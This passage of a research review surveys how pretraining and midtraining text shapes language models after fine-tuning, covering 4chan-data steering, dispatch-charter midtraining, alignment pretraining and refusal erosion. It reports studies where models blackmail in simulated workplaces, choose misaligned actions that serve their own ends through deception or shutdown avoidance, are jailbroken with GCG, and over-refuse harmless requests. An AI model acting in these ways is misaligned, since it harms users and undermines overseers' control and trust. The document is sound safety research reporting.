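Comparing results at a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model was then far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). With gentler steering, it also did somewhat better on Real Toxicity Prompts, scoring about 20 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached that score at a loss of 2.72. The large advantage is therefore specific to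 ToxiGen. Li and colleagues also trained toxicity probes on ToxiGen, and if the steering directions came from those probes, the method had an advantage on similar text.

They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, the 7.5-point difference between the steered models could easily be chance, and the two had again lost different amounts of general ability.

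### What happened after SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, which is necessary to test for a latent effect or a change of sign, as defined earlier. They used general collections of instructions, questions and code for SFT, and UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, for DPO.

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen after SFT | Real Toxicity Prompts after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO |
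|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

SFT removed the 4chan models' disadvantage but gave them only a small lead. On ToxiGen, the model with a 10% share of 4chan data was 8.10 points worse than the clean model before SFT and 1.65 points better after it. The models at all four 4chan shares were less toxic than the clean model on both tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All four were compared with the same pair of clean models, so they would all look good if that pair was unusually toxic.

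DPO had a much larger effect. Compared with the base model, it lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by only 2.54 points and the 10% model's by 22.05. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 10% model ended up 16.65 points less toxic than the clean one. Its general ability was almost the same, with a loss of 2.73 compared with the clean model's 2.71. The model with 5% 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model on both tests and had a marginally lower loss.

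The evidence that fine-tuning reverses the effect of toxic pretraining data therefore comes mainly from DPO, although most of the paper's detoxification experiments use steering. For both SFT and DPO, the best share of toxic data was 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts and 15% on ToxiGen, but scores at the two shares differed by less than 0.6 points. It is unclear why DPO helped so much more than SFT. Perhaps the preferred answers in UltraFeedback tend to be politer than the rejected ones, and a model that represents toxicity clearly can learn from the contrast.

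The experiment does not establish whether toxicity itself was responsible. Every model trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, but the 4chan models also trained on additional text, which was informal conversation as well as toxic. A model given the same amount of polite forum posts would have been a useful control. The additional text did not make the models much more capable. When Li and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%.

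### A separate direction for toxicity

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a model represents concepts. A neural network often represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also changes others. They define the entanglement of a feature as its greatest overlap with any other:

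entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0, when a feature is perpendicular to all the others, to 1, when it lies on the same line as another. For example, if three features share a plane and their lines are evenly spread, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity instead lies at 0 degrees and the other two features at 80 and 100, toxicity has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Moving the activations one unit along the toxicity direction then shifts the other features by 0.17 units instead of 0.5. Steering can therefore remove toxicity with less damage to the other two features, although they are hard to separate from each other.

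To test whether more data gives a feature a more separate direction, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains. Each chain loops through the same four symbols by its own rule. This gave 12 features, but the model had only four dimensions, so at least one pair of features had to overlap by 0.43 or more. They varied how much data came from one of the chains and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the well-represented chains had an entanglement of around 0.8. Features from the rare chain started higher and fell sharply towards that level as that chain's data increased.

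In the 1-billion-parameter models, they trained probes on every attention head to classify 8,960 ToxiGen texts as toxic or not. They did not measure entanglement in these models because the full set of features is unknown. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the difference. The 4chan model also had more heads with very high probe accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the 30 most accurate heads.

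This evidence supports the explanation only indirectly. Probe accuracy measures how well toxicity can be read from the activations, and a concept can be easy to read while still overlapping with others. The comparison also used the 25% model, although steering worked best at 10%, and the toy experiment doesn't explain why more toxic text should eventually make correction harder. The losses complicate the explanation further, because steering at the same medium or strong setting raised the 4chan model's loss by about twice as much as the clean model's. The 4chan model's increase was smaller only relative to the amount of toxicity removed, and this was clear only on ToxiGen.

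Research on factual knowledge gives the general idea some independent support. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely to represent a factual relation linearly if its subjects and objects often occurred together in the pretraining text. The link held throughout pretraining, but it is a correlation and concerns facts such as capital cities rather than toxicity.

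The benefit of 4chan data was partly visible before correction. When Li and colleagues asked the base models whether a text was toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan data. A developer who tested recognition as well as generation would have seen evidence for including the toxic text as well as evidence against it.

### Other experiments on filtering

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the closest support in *Safety Pretraining*, though they measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxic language. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them instruction tuning that included refusals, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on the text rated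 safest. Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten with explanations of the risks reduced the figure to 33.6%, so a model can apparently learn about harmful subjects without training on the original text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, that training on safe text alone worked badly, but their base models already showed the problem. Base models trained only on safe text completed harmful prompts more often than those also trained on rewritten or labelled harmful material and examples of refusals. This is the reverse of the base-model result with 4chan, probably because explanations and refusals teach a model how to respond to harmful content, while raw forum posts mainly teach it to write similar posts.

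Other results favour filtering. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied small models without post-training. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. The 4chan experiment lacked this kind of control. The result agrees with the finding that toxic text makes base models worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered text about AI, and the difference between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after post-training but did not reverse.

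The benefit of including harmful text in pretraining may depend on the type of content. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that "bad" data helps only with propensities, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can show these without precise knowledge, whereas specialist facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

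In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how filtering pretraining data affects later refusal training. They removed medical text from this data for 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. When they removed individual medical tokens, the model refused medical questions twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

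The first result seems to contradict the idea that a model must know a subject to learn how to handle it. Rathi and Radford argue that the model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, their filtered models distinguished medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The same method doesn't work for toxic text, because it consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text.

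Filtering out knowledge also has limits, because a model may infer what the filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial medical world in which a model could learn that a drug causes heart failure but should refuse requests to name a drug that causes it. They removed every text that named a drug in answer to such a request and kept the texts describing side effects. After safety training and further fine-tuning on harmless data, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful requests. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

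## Documents about motives, followed by ambiguous fine-tuning

Pretraining text might also influence what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. If honest answers please the user in every example, the model could learn to be honest or learn to please. The examples fit both motives equally well, so which one the model learns must depend on something else, and the documents it trained on earlier are an obvious candidate.

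The standard formula for updating odds makes the idea more precise. Let X and Y be two rules that a model could learn:

odds of X over Y after fine-tuning = odds before × P(examples | X) ÷ P(examples | Y)

When both rules predict every example equally well, the two probabilities cancel, so the odds are the same as they were after pretraining. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but the formula helps explain several of the results.

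### One dispatch decision

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They generated two sets of documents, including company memos and blog posts, about a fictional world in which AI dispatchers assign voyages to crews of sailors. In one set, the dispatchers follow a charter whose rules for allocating work never mention money. In the other, they maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

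The main experiments used three copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters. One copy was midtrained on 190 million tokens of charter documents and another on the same amount of profit documents, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The third, a control, was trained on ordinary text alone. All three then went through the same general instruction tuning and the same supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 dispatch decisions.

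Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any speciality the voyage requires. Four tie-breakers then choose among the qualified crews, starting with the fewest voyages that year. One of the SFT examples concerns a five-day voyage for three sailors, with a difficulty of 4 and a required speciality in tide timing. Five crews have bid for it:

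| Crew | Skill | Fixed fee | Wages for 15 sailor-days | Speciality supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 | 300 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 225 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 450 | 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 525 | 45 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 675 | 110 | 890 |

All five crews have the speciality and are under the weekly limit, but only Kest is skilled enough. Kest is also the cheapest, so both motives lead to the same choice. The example's one-line answer assigns the voyage to Kest and gives no reason.

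With a different price, the motives would lead to different choices. If Kest's fixed fee were 400 coins instead of 40, its total would be 765, 50% more than Uvara's. The charter would still require Kest, but a profit-maximising dispatcher would hire Uvara. Baines and colleagues tested the models on such conflicts, in which the crew the charter required cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one.

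### Ambiguous examples, and a few that were not

Each table cell shows the percentage of conflicts in which the model chose the charter's crew, followed by the percentage in which it chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Before the dispatch examples | After ambiguous examples | After 2% favoured profit | After 2% favoured the charter |
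|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

After fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had a similar but weaker effect on the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and no effect on the one with 4 billion.

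Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with conflicts resolved in favour of the other motive. The charter model's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. Midtraining on a billion tokens of charter documents instead of 190 million raised the charter model's rate after the same change only from 13% to 17%.

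The paper states that the 2% reversed the preference in either direction, but its figures show this only for the charter model. The profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. It chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control model given the same examples, so the profit documents still had a considerable influence.

The 164 examples also matter more than their share of the data suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both motives and so favour neither. For the charter model, maximising profit explains all 8,192 examples and following the charter explains all but 164, so by the odds formula the model should switch to maximising profit.

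Another mixture is harder to explain this way. It contained 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favoured the charter and 10% that favoured profit. The evidence was balanced, so the documents should still have determined the outcome, yet most of their effect disappeared. Fine-tuning data with mistakes in both directions could have the same result.

The documents kept more of their effect in a different setting. Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), in which a model trains on documents about the principles it should follow and then on examples of following them. The test measures how often the model takes harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated workplaces. When 2% of the examples contradicted the principles, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20%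 of the examples contradicted the principles, the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as for the original model.

Most of the dispatch results come from a single training run for each combination of documents and examples. The control models give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Four controls based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model differed only in the amount of ordinary text used in midtraining, but after the ambiguous examples they followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a difference of 10 or 15 points between two models, but almost certainly not the difference between 90% and 5%.

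### Rules that the examples never demonstrated

Developers would also like to use documents to teach behaviour that they cannot demonstrate in fine-tuning. To test whether this works, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on conflicts resolved in favour of the charter. Five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew determined the outcome in some of these examples, but the other two, the weekly limit and a tie-breaker, never did.

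The control model learned the five demonstrated rules as well as the charter model did, so the documents were unnecessary for learning those rules. On conflicts that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The rate rose from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Even this test was easier than the situation developers face, because the documents included worked examples of the two rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate test with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and ambiguous SFT, the full set of documents raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents without worked examples raised them only to 37%.

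A second invented setting gave a less favourable result. The documents described Python 4, a fictional programming language, and the SFT examples demonstrated four of its rules. Four other rules, such as writing AND in capitals, appeared only in the documents. Before SFT, GLM-4.5-Air followed the document-only rules in 74.6% of tests designed to require them. This fell to 67.8% after SFT on 256 examples and 49.6% after SFT on 1,024. The control model scored near zero throughout, so the documents had a clear effect at first, which shrank with fine-tuning. Perhaps the model learned from the examples that Python 4 programs did not need to follow those rules.

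### Reinforcement learning, and what the models say

The documents had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason reliably, so they trained a base Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. After SFT on ambiguous examples, the model with charter documents followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. (The paper's text gives the gain as 34 points, but its full results show 20.) After GRPO on the ambiguous task without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

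GRPO rewards the right choice regardless of the reason for it, so it may have strengthened the preference the model started with. Before any dispatch training, the model with charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (32% vs. 26%).

When the model could reason in writing, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and this advantage shrank slightly over 256 training steps. The model often used charter rules in its reasoning to narrow the options, sometimes copying phrases exactly from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It had evidently kept the information, but Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it forgot some of the rules when choosing or disregarded them.

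After SFT, a model's answers in conversation were also a poor guide to its behaviour. Baines and colleagues questioned two GLM-4.5-Air models trained on the charter documents, one then fine-tuned on purely ambiguous examples and the other on a set in which 2% of examples favoured profit. The two models were about equal in how well they did on a quiz about the charter, how fully they recited its rules, and how often they put fairness ahead of money in everyday questions, such as whether a supplier who is owed the next order should lose it to a cheaper one. But in dispatch decisions, the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other did so 13% of the time.

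### In what sense was the effect hidden?

The ambiguous examples never mention the charter, so the models must have learned to describe it from the documents. A developer could presumably have found this knowledge by asking the model about the charter before training it on the dispatch examples. However, the developer could not have told from the answers whether the model would act on the charter, since the two models that described it equally well went on to behave very differently.

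The dispatch test already showed a difference between the models before they were fine-tuned on the ambiguous examples. The charter model chose the charter's crew in 33% of conflicts and the profit model did so in 19%, a gap of 14 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 85 points. By the definitions used in this report, the effect grew rather than appearing from near zero.

About a quarter of both models' earlier answers were unreadable, so some of the gap's growth came from learning to do the task at all. But the gap also widens, from 31 to 88 points, among answers that chose either the charter's crew or the cheapest one. The ambiguous examples therefore strengthened existing preferences, which the odds formula does not predict. The earlier scores come from models that had already been through general instruction tuning, and Baines and colleagues did not report dispatch scores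 for the base models, where the gap may have been smaller.

They did calculate L, the change between the two gaps, in another experiment based on *Model Spec Midtraining*. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and the SFT examples expressed only the liking. If the documents determine what a model learns from the examples, the examples should increase its preference for affordability or America more when it has trained on the matching documents. Across six models and two values, L was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Three of the models trained on the America documents were more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. Documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but apparently not reliably.

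### Documents about AI

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to control what a model learns from harmful examples. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave unsafely only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt stating that the mode was on. The model could learn to give harmful advice everywhere or only in that mode.

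Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same SFT and system prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests of misconduct, the average rates were 17% and 41%. The result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. Openly describing the unsafe behaviour in the system prompt during fine-tuning, then leaving that description out afterwards, was simpler and reduced harmful advice more.

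In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, documents about AI visibly changed the base models, and post-training mostly weakened the effect. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. About 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Some models were trained on documents in which the AIs behaved well, and others on documents in which they behaved badly.

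The test presents such situations with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends through deception, for example, or by avoiding shutdown. The researchers tested the base models and then tested them again after identical SFT and DPO. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the documents covered:

| Documents added | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
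|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |

Including documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and, on somewhat different prompts, by 21.7 points after post-training. A developer who tested the base models would have correctly chosen to add these documents. Deciding when to add them would have been harder, because adding them only in the last part of pretraining produced a better base model but a worse final model than adding them throughout.

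The documents about misbehaving AI produced a less expected result. When they were included throughout pretraining, the base model made misaligned choices more often than the one without added documents, but after post-training it made them less often. On another 1,503 questions, taken from a textbook and not covered by the documents, the two base models made misaligned choices at nearly the same rate (40.1% and 39.6%). After post-training, the rates were 19.0% for the model with the documents and 29.2% for the one without. This fits the definition of a latent effect better than the dispatch result does, because the gap was half a point before post-training and about 10 points after it.

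The researchers suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan models, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The reversal did not occur when the documents appeared only in midtraining. They trained each model once, using about 20,000 GPU hours, so nobody knows whether the reversal would recur in a second run.

### Does the effect last?

Researchers disagree about whether such effects survive the longer post-training that commercial models receive. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a preliminary test on a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI from *Alignment Pretraining*, a second on the same amount of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and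 reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller, and these differences mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents. In conversation tests, the models trained on good and bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's well-being in difficult situations, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. The three models had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents.

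OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to a model, whatever the AIs in them do. The experiment also does not show why the differences are missing. Reinforcement learning may have removed them, or the documents may never have affected behaviour so far from their own subject matter.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported a more favourable result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained base models on stories about AIs acting admirably and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. After short, general SFT, the rate of blackmail in a simulated workplace was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. Neither the stories nor the documents were about blackmail.

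The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model. Two of these had the same general SFT and differed only in whether they had trained on the constitution documents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, states that the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout on tests of misconduct, agreement with the constitution and good conduct more broadly.

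Results from other groups suggest that these effects do not always last. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, July 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist pressure or conflict after SFT. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after SFT on 5,000 unrelated examples. The first model had also trained on much more relevant text (5.12 million tokens of documents against 0.19 million of answers), so its initial lead is weak evidence about which format works better.

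The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible because the reinforcement learning was very different. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to reasoning tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from cheating in training that rewards cheating. The documents also differed, as Anthropic's discussed the principles behind good behaviour at length, whereas OpenAI's mostly showed AIs making particular choices. Applying both kinds of reinforcement learning to models trained on each set of documents would help separate these explanations.

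## Safety text read last before fine-tuning

Comparing models after SFT, like comparing base models, can miss effects of pretraining data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one model on different text just before SFT. The copies refused harmful requests about equally often after SFT, but some lost much more of this behaviour than others in the next stage of post-training.

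Lu and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. The copies differed only in the content of this final window:

- ordinary web pages
- web pages chosen by a different quality filter
- normative text, such as documents about how AI models should behave and surveys of people's values
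- safety text, which contains harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then went through DPO on 60,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference set also used in the 4chan experiment. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with three random seeds. They seem to have trained on each final window only once, so it is unknown how much results would vary by chance between two windows of the same kind of text.

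### Refusal erosion and protection

The researchers tested refusal on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe half of XSTest. They counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. If R is the percentage of requests that a model refuses, then:

refusal erosion E = R after SFT − R after DPO

protection P = E of the web copy − E of the other copy

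After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over the three sets. DPO lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points, to 57.3%, and the safety copy's by 24.0 points, to 64.2%. The protection is the difference between these two drops, 8.2 points.

Protection is calculated the same way as L, as the change between two gaps, with the first gap measured after SFT. The safety copy was 1.3 points behind before DPO and 6.9 points ahead after it, so the average protection was 8.2 points. About two thirds of that average comes from XSTest, where protection was 16.2 points, compared with 5.2 on BeaverTails and 3.3 on AdvBench.

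UltraFeedback mainly favours helpful answers, so the loss of refusals was a side effect. To see whether other training had the same side effect, Lu and colleagues applied GRPO to the web and safety copies, rewarding them for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copies reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7% respectively, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues also tried Countdown, a task that combines given numbers to reach a target, and DPO on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. They then repeated the main experiment with Pythia-1B, a model from another family.

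| Model and training after SFT | Refusal lost by the web copy | Refusal lost by the safety copy | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo, GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The safety copy lost fewer points in every row, so the effect is probably not a quirk of one training method. But a smaller loss does not always mean a safer result. After the Chatbot Arena training, the safety copy ended only about 1 point ahead because it had started 1.3 points behind. When Lu and colleagues lowered the learning rate for UltraFeedback, the safety copy again lost less, but the two copies ended with similar scores.

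### Which text protected refusal, and in what order

Among the other windows, the filtered web pages and the mathematics gave no protection, while the normative text helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but worsened results on BeaverTails. The normative text contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety copy probably did not keep its refusals just because it had seen such phrases more often. Lu and colleagues suspect that the combination of harmful scenarios and critiques matters, but did not test the two parts separately.

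The synthetic educational text complicates this explanation because it contains no particular safety material, yet it gave strong protection on XSTest and some on BeaverTails. After DPO, the safety copy refused significantly more often overall than every other copy except the educational-text copy (p = 0.59). Three seeds are too few to show that these two copies had equal refusal rates, but safety text is evidently not the only kind that can help.

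A seventh copy skipped the final window and went straight from the original checkpoint to SFT. It lost 37.8 points of refusal under DPO. A final window of ordinary web text reduced this loss by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by a further 8.2.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the safety text had to come last. They trained one copy on 500 million tokens of filtered web text followed by 500 million of safety text, and another on the same two sets in the opposite order. With safety text last, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points. With safety text first, it lowered refusal by 35.9 points, slightly more than in the copy trained on web text alone, so the benefit was gone after 500 million tokens of web text.

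The main experiment went through the safety corpus 2.3 times because the corpus has only 219 million tokens. A single pass gave most of the same protection, so repetition was not the reason for the benefit.

### How much safety text it takes

The 49-billion-token checkpoint was trained on very little text by current standards, so Lu and colleagues trained later checkpoints on the same 500 million tokens to test whether the effect would hold in a longer run. The figures below include test requests that overlap with the safety corpus, so the first figure is higher than 8.2.

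| Tokens before the final window | Size of the window relative to them | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it may not differ from zero. In the last row, there was also less damage to prevent, because the web copy made from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused about 85% of the requests after DPO, including 99.7% of those in AdvBench. Longer pretraining alone may have made refusal more durable.

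Another comparison avoids this problem by keeping the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shrinking the window. The protection was still clear with 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of the earlier training, and close to zero with 5 million. The amount of safety text therefore matters, but these results do not establish that the protection depends on its share of all training.

If safety text's share of the training data is what matters, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1%. That would fit within a midtraining stage the length of Olmo 3's, but it would require repeating the 219-million-token corpus more than 180 times or writing far more material.

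### What the extra refusals were worth

The safety copy also refused more requests that it should have answered. Lu and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline requests that models tend to refuse. In a separate set of replies, the safety copy kept 13.5 more points of refusal on these requests than the web copy did, compared with 3.1 on AdvBench, 5.6 on BeaverTails and 13.2 on XSTest. The window seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, largely regardless of whether a request was harmful. The extra refusals may be avoidable, because the two Pythia copies refused OR-Bench-Hard requests almost equally often after DPO (37.8% and 37.7%).

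Keeping more refusals did not clearly make the replies less harmful. Ratings from WildGuard, a classifier of both refusal and harm, confirmed the difference in refusals but showed at most a weak difference in harm. This may be because a small model that tries to answer a dangerous request can fail to produce anything useful.

Measures of harm have their own weaknesses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models and found that refusal scores and harm scores often led to different conclusions. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge rated many of these replies unsafe. The weak difference in harm therefore leaves the safety benefit of the retained refusals unproven, but doesn't prove that they were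 worthless.

The safety window also slightly reduced capability. After DPO, the safety copy averaged 40.2% on four general benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the web copy. This gap was already there after SFT.

### Were the copies equal after SFT?

Lu and colleagues describe the six copies as statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy after SFT. For overall refusal, the difference between the web and safety copies had a p-value of 0.069, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the two were equal. With only three seeds per copy, a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence that they were equal.

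A joint test of all six copies casts more doubt on the claim. It gave F = 3.3, or p of about 0.04 for six groups of three runs, so by the usual standard the copies as a group differed in refusal after SFT. The Pythia copies were further apart, at 84.3% for the web copy and 79.6% for the safety copy.

These differences do not explain the protection, because the safety copies started with lower refusal rates than the web copies and ended with higher ones. A developer choosing between the web and safety copies by their refusal rates after SFT would have missed the effect and had a slight reason to pick the web copy, whose refusal rate later fell more.

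Some of the other matching scores are uninformative. The safety copy scored 24.8% on MMLU after SFT, which is no better than guessing. Scores on the refusal test were instead close to the maximum, with both copies refusing nearly nine requests in ten. The test also counts each reply only as a refusal or not, so, like accuracy, it can hide differences in probability. Comparing the probabilities of refusal after SFT might have revealed one, but Lu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

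A probe based on an activation direction associated with refusal did not cleanly separate the web and safety copies. DPO also changed the weights of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so smaller weight changes don't explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. These checks rule out some simple explanations, but the copies were certainly not identical. Having trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of safety text, the safety copy would almost surely have assigned higher probabilities to new safety text than the web copy.

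### Skills that last longer under further fine-tuning

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect with ordinary skills. Companies often release models that others then fine-tune for another purpose, which can damage what the models learned in post-training. Feng and colleagues tested whether including some of the post-training data in pretraining would reduce the damage.

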